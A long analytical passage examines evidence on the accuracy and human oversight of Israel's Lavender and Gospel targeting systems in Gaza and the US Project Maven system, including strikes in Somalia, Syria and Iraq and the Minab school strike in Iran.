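| All residents | 2,260,000 | 0.16% |
| All adults | 1,110,000 | 0.33% |
| Adult men | 535,000 | 0.69% |

Even in the narrowest group, Lavender would have correctly left more than 99% of civilian men off the list. The number of militants has little effect on this result. With 30,000 instead of 40,000, the share of civilian adult men wrongly listed would be 0.68%.

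The 10% figure is the chance that a man on the list was a civilian, which is what an officer looking at a name needs to know, while the 0.69% figure is the chance that a civilian man in Gaza was on the list, or about one in 145. If the 10% had applied to all civilian men, Lavender would have wrongly flagged 53,500 of them, more than the total number of people on the list.

The risk also varied widely among civilians. If the officers' descriptions of Lavender's mistakes are accurate, police officers, civil defence workers, men whose brothers were militants and men who had bought second-hand phones from militants were at much greater risk than the average of one in 145.

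If officers lowered the threshold and the false positive rate among civilian men rose from 0.69% to 2%, Lavender would flag 10,700 civilian men. If it still found 33,300 militants, about 24% of the people on the list would be civilians. A check at one threshold is therefore weak evidence of the accuracy of a longer list made at a lower threshold.

The size of the list is another reason to doubt that only 10% of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. At that rate, 33,300 were marked correctly. If Israel's estimate of 30,000 Hamas members was about right, Lavender would have had to find almost all of them and several thousand members of Islamic Jihad as well. That is hard to believe, because the software was searching for junior militants whom Israel had not tracked before. Perhaps the estimate was too low, or the army counted people as Hamas whom the estimate left out. Otherwise, the error rate at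 the peak was higher than 10%.

### The technical objections from Human Rights Watch

Human Rights Watch published its analysis in September 2024. It had no access to the software and worked from official statements, press reports, interviews and material the military had published, some apparently by mistake. One important source was a 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

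The presentation described positive-unlabelled learning. Developers usually train a classifier on labelled examples of both categories, here militants and civilians, but in this method they have labelled examples of only one, people already suspected of being militants. The program compares the suspects with everyone else, mostly civilians but also some undiscovered militants, and then searches that group for people who resemble the suspects.

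Researchers use this method when they have no reliable examples of one category. Human Rights Watch concludes that applying it to a large population relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork", which is too harsh a judgement of the method in general. But the usual ways of estimating its errors assume that the labelled examples are typical of everyone the program is looking for. The examples used in Gaza probably were not typical, because Israeli intelligence knew more about senior militants than about junior ones.

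The Gospel seems to have had a related problem. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank that supports close US-Israeli military ties, found that the system had data on targets but not on non-targets, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since corrected this. The criticism is more persuasive because the institute is sympathetic to Israel.

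Human Rights Watch also objects to the proxies, or indirect signs of militancy, that such a program might use. Moving house or changing phones is not illegal or threatening, and war makes both more common. By November 2023 Israeli attacks and evacuation orders had displaced about 1.7 million people in Gaza. If Lavender still treated frequent moves as suspicious, it would have been brittle in the conditions in which the army used it. Developers could have removed such signs or reduced their weight, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

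The labels in the training data are another concern. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. It raises the possibility that the military applied similarly broad definitions when it trained Lavender, in which case the software would search for people who resembled civilians. Abraham's source claimed that the training data included civil defence workers, which is more direct evidence, although it comes from one unnamed person.

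The organisation is partly right to say that the outputs of Lavender and the Gospel are impossible to check. An analyst who sees a score of 85 may have no way to learn which messages, contacts or movements produced it, but can still look for separate evidence that the man is a militant. The staff who examined the sample must have tried to do this. The opaque score makes checking slower, and officers with 20 seconds had no time for it.

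The military can estimate a phone's location from the towers it connects to or obtain its GPS data. Human Rights Watch argues that neither is accurate enough for a precision attack. It gives no error distances, and its argument is stronger for towers than for GPS, which can usually place a phone outdoors to within several metres. The officers and Human Rights Watch agree that someone else may be carrying the target's phone, a problem that better positioning would not solve.

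Location data can also lead the military to think that civilians are absent. Israeli officers showed journalists a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used data from more than a million phones to show where residents had left. Officers said the map informed which actions they took in an area and which weapons they used. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, the only power station had stopped, and bombing had damaged the phone network. Residents who had stayed but whose phones had no power or connection could therefore appear to have left.

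In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like data from this system in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how it was used. A senior Israeli military source told the Guardian that the military had a "very accurate" measure of how many civilians had left a building shortly before a strike, with an algorithm that showed green, yellow or red. The measure might work well where drones can watch people leave, but phone signals alone cannot show whether a building is empty or full of people whose phones are dead.

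## Gaza: whether the software or the rules of engagement caused the errors

Abraham's sources blamed the software, the officers who approved its output and the commanders who set the rules. The unreliability argument is about software errors that supervisors fail to catch. But if commanders knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and accepted the result, the main cause of the deaths was the rules of engagement, which tell troops when and against whom they may use force. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and the Israeli military rejects much of it.

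### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military (IDF 2024) published its main statement on the systems in June 2024 and updated it on 19 October 2026. It calls Lavender a "general-purpose database that organizes and cross-references layers of several existing intelligence sources" and denies that it is a list of people cleared for attack. It says the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. Under the military's procedures, an analyst independently examines the basis for each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither system may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The military says both systems make errors less likely.

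The military's account describes what the procedures require, but the military gives no error rate, typical review time or figure for how many suggestions analysts reject. A ban on relying solely on Lavender is also weak protection if officers can satisfy it by listening for a man's voice.

In April 2024 the Israeli military denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool for "finding new terrorists". The military may mean that only an analyst can formally identify someone as a terrorist, in which case the denial does not rule out that Lavender produces scores.

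The dispute resumed in September 2026 over *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. WBOI's review, *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), describes interviews with 24 disguised soldiers and intelligence staff. One of them claimed that the military had approved 500 civilian deaths for a single high-value target.

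The military replied to the film *NAZA* on 1 October. It denied ever planning or approving a strike that it expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number", Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It said binding directives had never automatically authorised endangering a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior operative. It also said the interviewees mostly knew only the early, intelligence stages of targeting. According to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, the military had no copy of the film and worked partly from the account of a representative who had attended a screening.

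The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* fairly objects that the film's only support for the 500 figure is one interviewee. It adds that the 24 people discuss different subjects, so their number does not corroborate any single allegation. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece hostile to the film, reports that The Guardian, which produced the film, says the 24 included people involved in operations and final authorisation. Whether or not they did, an intelligence analyst is a good witness to how long he spent checking a name, even if he is a poor witness to a commander's final decision.

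### The Washington Post investigation

The most useful check on Abraham's reporting is Dwoskin (2024), *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post article that drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of the interviewees confirmed that Lavender scored people.

People in the military began to doubt the software years before the war. An internal audit found that some software for processing Arabic could not interpret key slang. For example, Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. Two people said an audit of a language tool had found it less accurate than a human officer. Unit 8200 was meanwhile cutting its Arabic specialists, which presumably left fewer people able to notice such mistakes.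 Analysts could open the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm.

After 7 October, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock to produce targets. Checking a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Two people said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroboration. Another person, who said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male, thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

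The intelligence officer also explained how his unit estimated how many civilians were present before a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. According to the NZ Herald's republished text, analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the system showed green and a commander could decide whether to bomb. The method missed people whose phones were dead and children who had no phones. Suppose a district has 1,000 residents, half of them children without phones, and half of the adults' phones are dead. Even if nobody has left, the tower detects 250 phones, and an analyst who counts each phone as one person gets a green light. That mistake would come from a crude formula that someone chose, and a better classifier would not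 fix it.

Sources also confirmed to a London Review of Books reporter that the military had used Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? widely. Together, the three sets of reporting are strong evidence that the tools played a large part in the war. Any agreement on details is weaker evidence, because the reporters relied on unnamed sources and may have spoken to some of the same people.

### The disagreement about seconds-long approvals

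In their 2026 study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues use the Post's reporting to question the first accounts of Lavender. In a footnote, they call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect". They write that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only the Post's article and treat the wider controversy as beyond their paper's scope.

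The article supports part of this. It gives a range of three minutes to five hours for reviews, which contradicts any claim that every review took seconds, and people, not software, decided to relax the corroboration rule. But the Post's sources also said that soldiers sometimes skipped corroboration or checked only that the target was male, which is close to what Abraham's sources described. The two accounts may also concern different work, since the Post's range covers the Gospel's recommendations as well as Lavender's in the early days of the war, while B.'s 20 seconds applied to people Lavender had marked. Kahn and colleagues' phrase "likely incorrect" is therefore too strong, though they may be right that commanders' choices mattered most.

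### Whether the classifier was wrong

Lavender made mistakes, and the army's own check reportedly found one name in ten wrong. No published data show whether analysts working without it would have made fewer. The audit that compared software with a human officer tested a language tool, not Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate, but finds no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while using it.

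Some of the apparent errors depend on how targets are defined. The military's procedures allow attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who directly take part in hostilities. If the training data also labelled civil defence workers as members, the people who chose the labels made the mistake, and a classifier that matched those labels more accurately would have reproduced it.

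To settle the question, investigators would need a random sample of the names Lavender marked throughout the war, with each person's score, the date and the best later evidence of who he was. They would also need a comparable sample of targets that analysts found without Lavender.

### Whether supervisors deferred to the software

The evidence that officers checked too little is stronger than the evidence that they trusted the software too much. An officer who checks only for a male voice because he was told to is obeying his superiors. The officer who told Abraham that one had to accept the machine's margin of error knew it made mistakes, so he was not overestimating its accuracy. Automation bias better describes the untrained soldiers who acted on Lavender's output alone. It does not describe the senior commanders, who could not defer to an algorithm if they did not know they were reading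 its results.

Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, warns that scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence. His own experiment found no evidence of it, though he cautions in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that this was a single study.

System logs could show how long reviewers kept each file open, what underlying intelligence they looked at and how often they rejected a name. If 10% of the names were wrong, a rejection rate of 1% would mean reviewers caught at most one mistake in ten. The written orders from October 2023 would show whether reviewers skipped checks on their own or because commanders told them to.

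### Whether commanders accepted the errors and the deaths

Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, said that in this war it accepted about 15 for a low-level militant. The New York Times reported 20. Even +972 Magazine presented its Lavender investigation as a story about both weak human oversight and "a permissive policy for casualties". In a follow-up article, it wrote that experts in international law and AI warfare saw the killing as "the result of concerted human decisions".

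A rough calculation shows how much the limit on civilian deaths could matter. Suppose the military bombed 100 homes from a list that was 90% correct, and each bomb killed 20 bystanders, the highest figure reported for junior militants. The attacks would kill 2,000 bystanders and 10 wrongly identified men. A perfect list would have prevented the deaths of the 10 men and the 200 people around them, about a tenth of the civilian deaths. The earlier limit of zero for junior militants would have prevented all 2,000 bystander deaths, provided the military knew who was at home. Real attacks killed varying numbers, but as long as most killed several bystanders, the limit would matter far more than Lavender's accuracy.

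The military denies "automatic authorization" under "binding" directives, but this does not exclude a ceiling beneath which commanders approved each strike individually. It also says that its procedures have led commanders to ask for more intelligence, change weapons and cancel strikes. Dated copies of the orders, Lavender's threshold on each date, and the expected and actual deaths from each strike would show which account is right.

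### What outsiders cannot check

Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so insiders talk anonymously and other outlets cannot confirm what they say, as Fortune noted in its report on Lavender. Outsiders do not know Lavender's criteria, how many people were attacked from its list, or which deaths resulted from a wrong identification.

An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) found from company records that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the 7 October attack, but this does not show how often the tools were wrong. According to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a toll of about 70,000.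 The death toll does not settle the matter either, because the ministry does not separate civilians from fighters.

Access to the military's files might not be enough to show whether the software or the rules of engagement caused the errors. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish summary of Ben Daniel's article, relays his claim that the military recorded as a terrorist everyone whom the algorithm had flagged and a strike had killed. If so, the military would have counted misidentified men as successes. Daniel also reports that investigators had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026. The military says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents, though the two figures may refer to different kinds of inquiry. Even 900 reviews would cover only 6% of the 15,000 targets the military said it struck in the first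 35 days of the war.

### The legal defence and its critics

Neither distinction nor proportionality forbids software from suggesting a target. Defenders argue that the attacker's duties stay the same and that better information makes them easier to fulfil. Shereshevsky and Mimran both defend the technology's potential more than its use in Gaza. Shereshevsky considers it plausible that military AI could help tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and equally plausible that it could produce vast numbers of inaccurate targets that people approve with little scrutiny. He says only evidence can settle the question. Mimran thinks Western militaries must adopt such tools to compete with rivals such as China, but he doubts that the tools have improved the quality of decisions as much as their speed.

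The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak are more critical. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their analysis of Lavender, they argue that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. A commander who expects one name in ten to be wrong has accepted many mistakes in advance. The main legal question is whether longer checks were feasible. If attacking more slowly would have left time for them, it is hard to argue that 20-second checks were the most the army could do.

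Shereshevsky suggests changing the law on proportionality. Courts could presume that a strike planned with such software is unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or states could permit such strikes only against high-value targets. The second rule would have barred the attacks on junior militants that Abraham's sources described. He acknowledges that militants might respond by hiding among civilians even more.

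Some critics reject the choice between blaming the software and blaming policy. Ben Daniel writes that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and that "what AI supplied was the means". He recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war at which Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, reported strikes on 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, and Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu replied "I don't care about targets" and told him to "bring down buildings".

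The story supports Ben Daniel's argument, because a shortage of approved targets was limiting the bombing and the Gospel could ease it. It also suggests that the government might have demanded heavy bombing without any software, which Shereshevsky treats as an open question. Either way, the Gospel would have kept the bombers supplied with targets even if every building it recommended had been lawful to strike, so the objection is not mainly about unreliability. Lavender's errors are still relevant to the objection in one respect, because commanders could get more names by lowering the threshold, while an army building each file by hand would have needed more analysts or more time.

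## Project Maven and the Minab school strike

Anonymous officers supplied most of the public account of Lavender, but named American officials have talked much more openly about Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for using AI in targeting. Outsiders still cannot say how often Maven has contributed to an attack on the wrong people. The question became urgent after 28 February 2026, when American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of a campaign that relied on Maven.

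### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Contractors trained computer-vision models to find objects such as people and vehicles in images, and US forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia began using the models in December 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then became the main contractor.

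Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, wanted more than labelled video. Katrina Manson, a reporter who published a book about the project in 2026, told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI directly to the people who run operations. According to a review of the book in the magazine Inside Story, the founders hoped better targeting would save soldiers' lives and seem to have given little thought to civilian casualties.

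The Maven Smart System grew out of that ambition. It is a decision-support system that puts drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a model finds a possible target in a live feed and the system draws a yellow box around it. A user selects the object and compares the available weapons, which the software can rank by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then picks a weapon, orders the attack and watches the result on the same system.

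Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff used to do this work on eight or nine systems, moving each detection between them by hand. Combining the systems removes a lot of slow copying, which caused mistakes. It also removes several points at which another person saw the object and could have asked what it was.

Maven later added language models, which Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that in the Iran war Maven used Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, when Claude's maker, Anthropic, was already in dispute with the Pentagon. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote that Maven would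 become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

### How accurate the image recognition was

The published accuracy figures for Maven's image recognition are out of date because they describe models from before 2025. Manson's book puts the detection accuracy of the earliest models below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that models had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

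In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The training data emphasised deserts, and Maven was less accurate in other environments. Military Times still cited the 60% figure in March 2026.

Khlaaf's and Whitworth's claims seem to conflict, but both may be about Maven. Khlaaf's range of 30 to 60%, for which she named no system, closely matches the Maven figures. Whitworth's claim that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's models equal or exceed human performance probably covers Maven too, because the agency took over production of Maven's computer-vision models in 2022. Both claims could be right if the models improved, or if the agency tested them on easier images.

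The figure "60% correct" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software missed four tanks in ten, which leaves enemies unharmed, or that four in ten of its labels were wrong, which could get a farmer killed.

A person is supposed to check each of the software's labels, so how often the military would strike the wrong thing depends on that review as well as on the software's accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 labels are right and the analyst judges each one correctly 84% of the time, whatever the software has suggested. The analyst approves about 50 correct labels and 6 wrong ones, so about 11% of the approved labels are wrong. If the analyst instead accepts every label, 40% are wrong.

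*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that soldiers saw the software's performance fall as the weather changed during its development, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. This counts against the premise that supervisors miss errors. In an exercise, however, the organisers know what the practice targets are and can check the software's results against them, which a unit at war often cannot do.

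### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 test in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

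Probasco reports that the corps, using a targeting cell of about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She based her account on observation of one exercise and interviews with people who had developed or used the system. The comparison is between practice targets and a real war, and it concerns speed and efficiency, so it does not show that the 20 people made as few mistakes as the 2,000.

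Cukor explains the saving in staff by saying that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as about 60 full-time analysts, and twenty full-time analysts would do a third as much. His percentages are an impression and he was not describing that cell in particular, but they suggest that scrutiny fell far less than staffing did.

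Army leaders hoped units would go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to strike or dismiss a target. Twenty people working without a break would have 72 seconds for each decision. That is longer than the 20 seconds B. described in Gaza, but still too short to find and study a recent photograph of a building.

Language models raised Maven's capacity again, from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, Manson told GZERO Media (2026). She also said that staff were losing the ability to cross-check what they approved. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before the system. Manson cautioned that this total was not necessarily the result of AI. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Since the software could apparently handle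 many more, something else was probably limiting the campaign by then.

CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is about speed and staffing and includes no error rates to support the claim about judgment.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried to measure Maven's effect on civilians. Airwars published the analysis in November with The Intercept, which ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes from the two years before that date and the two years after. The death counts are the minimums Airwars documented.

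| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with 64 strikes in one period and 153 in the other, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

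The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 the Trump administration also loosened the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these factors and writes that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions "nigh impossible".

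The comparison also mixes the two changes, because about nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules. A better test would compare those nine months with the period after Maven arrived, although it would involve few strikes. Figures from a place where the rules loosened and Maven was absent would also help.

The records also have weaknesses. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The way researchers found and recorded incidents may therefore have changed during the later period. A 2024 critique in Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, accused Airwars of attributing other forces' strikes to the United States, but its examples were much more recent.

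Official figures are no better as a check. In early 2020, US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child. Its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone.

The analysis therefore allows a wide range of estimates for Maven's contribution. If Maven made all the additional strikes possible and also made each one deadlier, it contributed to 54 of the 79 deaths. If it affected only the number of deaths per strike, it contributed to 19. If the new rules explain the whole change, it contributed to none and might have prevented some deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused. Shabibi is right that the data contain no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the data also don't show that it increased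 harm.

The earliest accuracy figures do not fill the gap. Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the terrain there should have been closer to the training data than terrain elsewhere. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. That suggests lax supervision, which could harm civilians even if the models worked well.

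### Strikes in Syria and Iraq

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from work. According to Shabibi's account of Manson's book, Maven detected their vehicle, which the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

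On that account, the software did better than the people watching the screens, because it was right that there was a vehicle. If the men were farm workers, as Barakat says, the mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat. Finding objects more accurately can therefore lead to more wrongful deaths when nobody has time to work out who is inside them.

The other case was in Iraq, where US aircraft struck sites in early February 2024. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars calls her statement the first time the US military had publicly linked AI to individual strikes. The attacks killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A Pentagon report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that a strike had killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI,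 a dead student, and US airstrikes*. A further report in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man. An Air Force general sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reported that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been used in the strike that killed him. Moore may have been describing the operation in general, in which case Maven might have had nothing to do with this target. Even a confirmed link would not prove that the software made an error, since it could have correctly found a militia's building and the blast could have killed a student nearby. But the command had publicly credited Maven within weeks of the strikes. If it could not determine whether Maven played a part here, it is unlikely to do better with strikes that attracted less attention.

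### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building was once inside the base, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the war, the school had a website and was active on social media.

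Early reports described one Tomahawk cruise missile, but later accounts of the Pentagon's investigation describe two, which hit the school and its grounds. The death tolls also differ:

- UN and Iranian officials gave a total of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, Military Times reported in March 2026.
- Al-Monitor reported an Iranian statement that the attack had killed 168 children aged seven to 12. The matching number suggests that someone had confused the total with the number of children.
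- Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, which Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible for the attack. The US government denied this, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, although Pentagon investigators were by then examining the attack as an American strike.

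### What investigators found

The Pentagon has not released the investigation. Most of the public account of it comes from officials who described it to Bloomberg. Several outlets repeat what those officials said, so their reports add little confirmation.

The central error was a database entry that still listed the school as a military facility. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual input, with an automated replacement that is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. These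 weaknesses are older than the Maven Smart System, and a campaign planned with paper maps could have made the same error.

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings at the school. Anyone who looked at a recent image would have had good reason to stop. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the underlying intelligence. Spending one more hour on each of the first 1,000 targets would have taken 25 analysts a working week, which is a small amount of work for a campaign the military had time to plan.

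The evidence for an AI role concerns how people used Maven. Officials familiar with the inquiry said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on it and expected it to identify old or conflicting intelligence, which it did not do. If so, they showed a form of automation bias in which people miss problems that the machine does not flag. Officials also said that the pace of the campaign had left less time for checks, and Erfan's summary lists staffing cuts as another cause.

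No published evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says so explicitly. Erfan's headline goes further than the article's findings, which list AI as one of several contributing causes. In March, former military officials had told the news site Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had supplied the outdated data. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence.

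Palantir has an obvious interest in that answer, and officials may have an interest in sharing the blame with a contractor. Both accounts can still be true, since the software may have worked as designed while its users trusted it to do a job it was not designed for. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because the target came from a record of what the building used to be.

Defenders can argue that Minab is a reason for more software. Some targeting experts want software that automatically compares targets with public sources such as Google Maps, which could flag a school for human review. Palantir has since built tools that recheck intelligence and flag information that might disqualify a target. Before the war, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 report from the US research organisation CNA, proposed software that would watch the area around a target and warn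 operators of civilians. These tools could well prevent a repeat of Minab. They could also encourage the same habit, because staff who expect an alert may stop looking for themselves. Nobody has published figures on how many schools or clinics such a check would miss.

Manson said US forces had struck about 12,000 targets by early April. If only one target in 1,000 were a civilian site with an outdated label, US forces would still have struck about 12 such sites.

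### The September 2026 hearing

Lawmakers had been asking about Maven's role since March, when more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days earlier. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that on 16 September witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

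The military has publicly answered this worry with Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision. The Pentagon declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in Iran. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the old target database and its delayed replacement, responded to Bloomberg's questions by saying that its analysts' work was thorough.

None of these replies addresses the witnesses' question of whether approval involves any real checking. At Minab, a human commander's formal authority did not prevent the strike. Cooper's statement would be more persuasive if the Pentagon also published how often commanders reject targets that Maven presents and how long they take to do it.

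### What critics may infer without records

When the military has no record of whether software contributed to a wrongful strike, the missing record does not show that the military is hiding something, as critics may be tempted to conclude, or that the software played no part, as defenders may. Central Command could not say whether AI had been used in one strike, even though the strike was part of an operation for which its own technology chief had credited Maven. A record is therefore about as likely to be missing when software contributed as when it did not.

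Critics can reasonably infer that Maven was involved in a campaign when officials say that it was. For Minab they can go a little further, since staff relied on Maven, according to the reported findings. But to show that Maven caused a death, an investigator would have to establish that the strike would not have happened if staff had worked without it. The database at Minab would have been wrong with or without Maven. It is unclear whether a slower process would have reached that building on the first day, or would have given someone time to look at a recent image.

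The lack of records weakens the case for Maven just as much. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Pentagon cannot show this without knowing which strikes used the software and how they turned out. It is fair to put the burden of proof on the Pentagon, because it is asking to use Maven and only it can keep the records.

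That supports a narrower conclusion than many critics want. It is a strong reason to require records and independent review, but a reason to forbid the software only if the military refuses them or the records show poor results. Secrecy is a poor excuse for refusing, because inspectors with security clearances could examine the files without publishing them.

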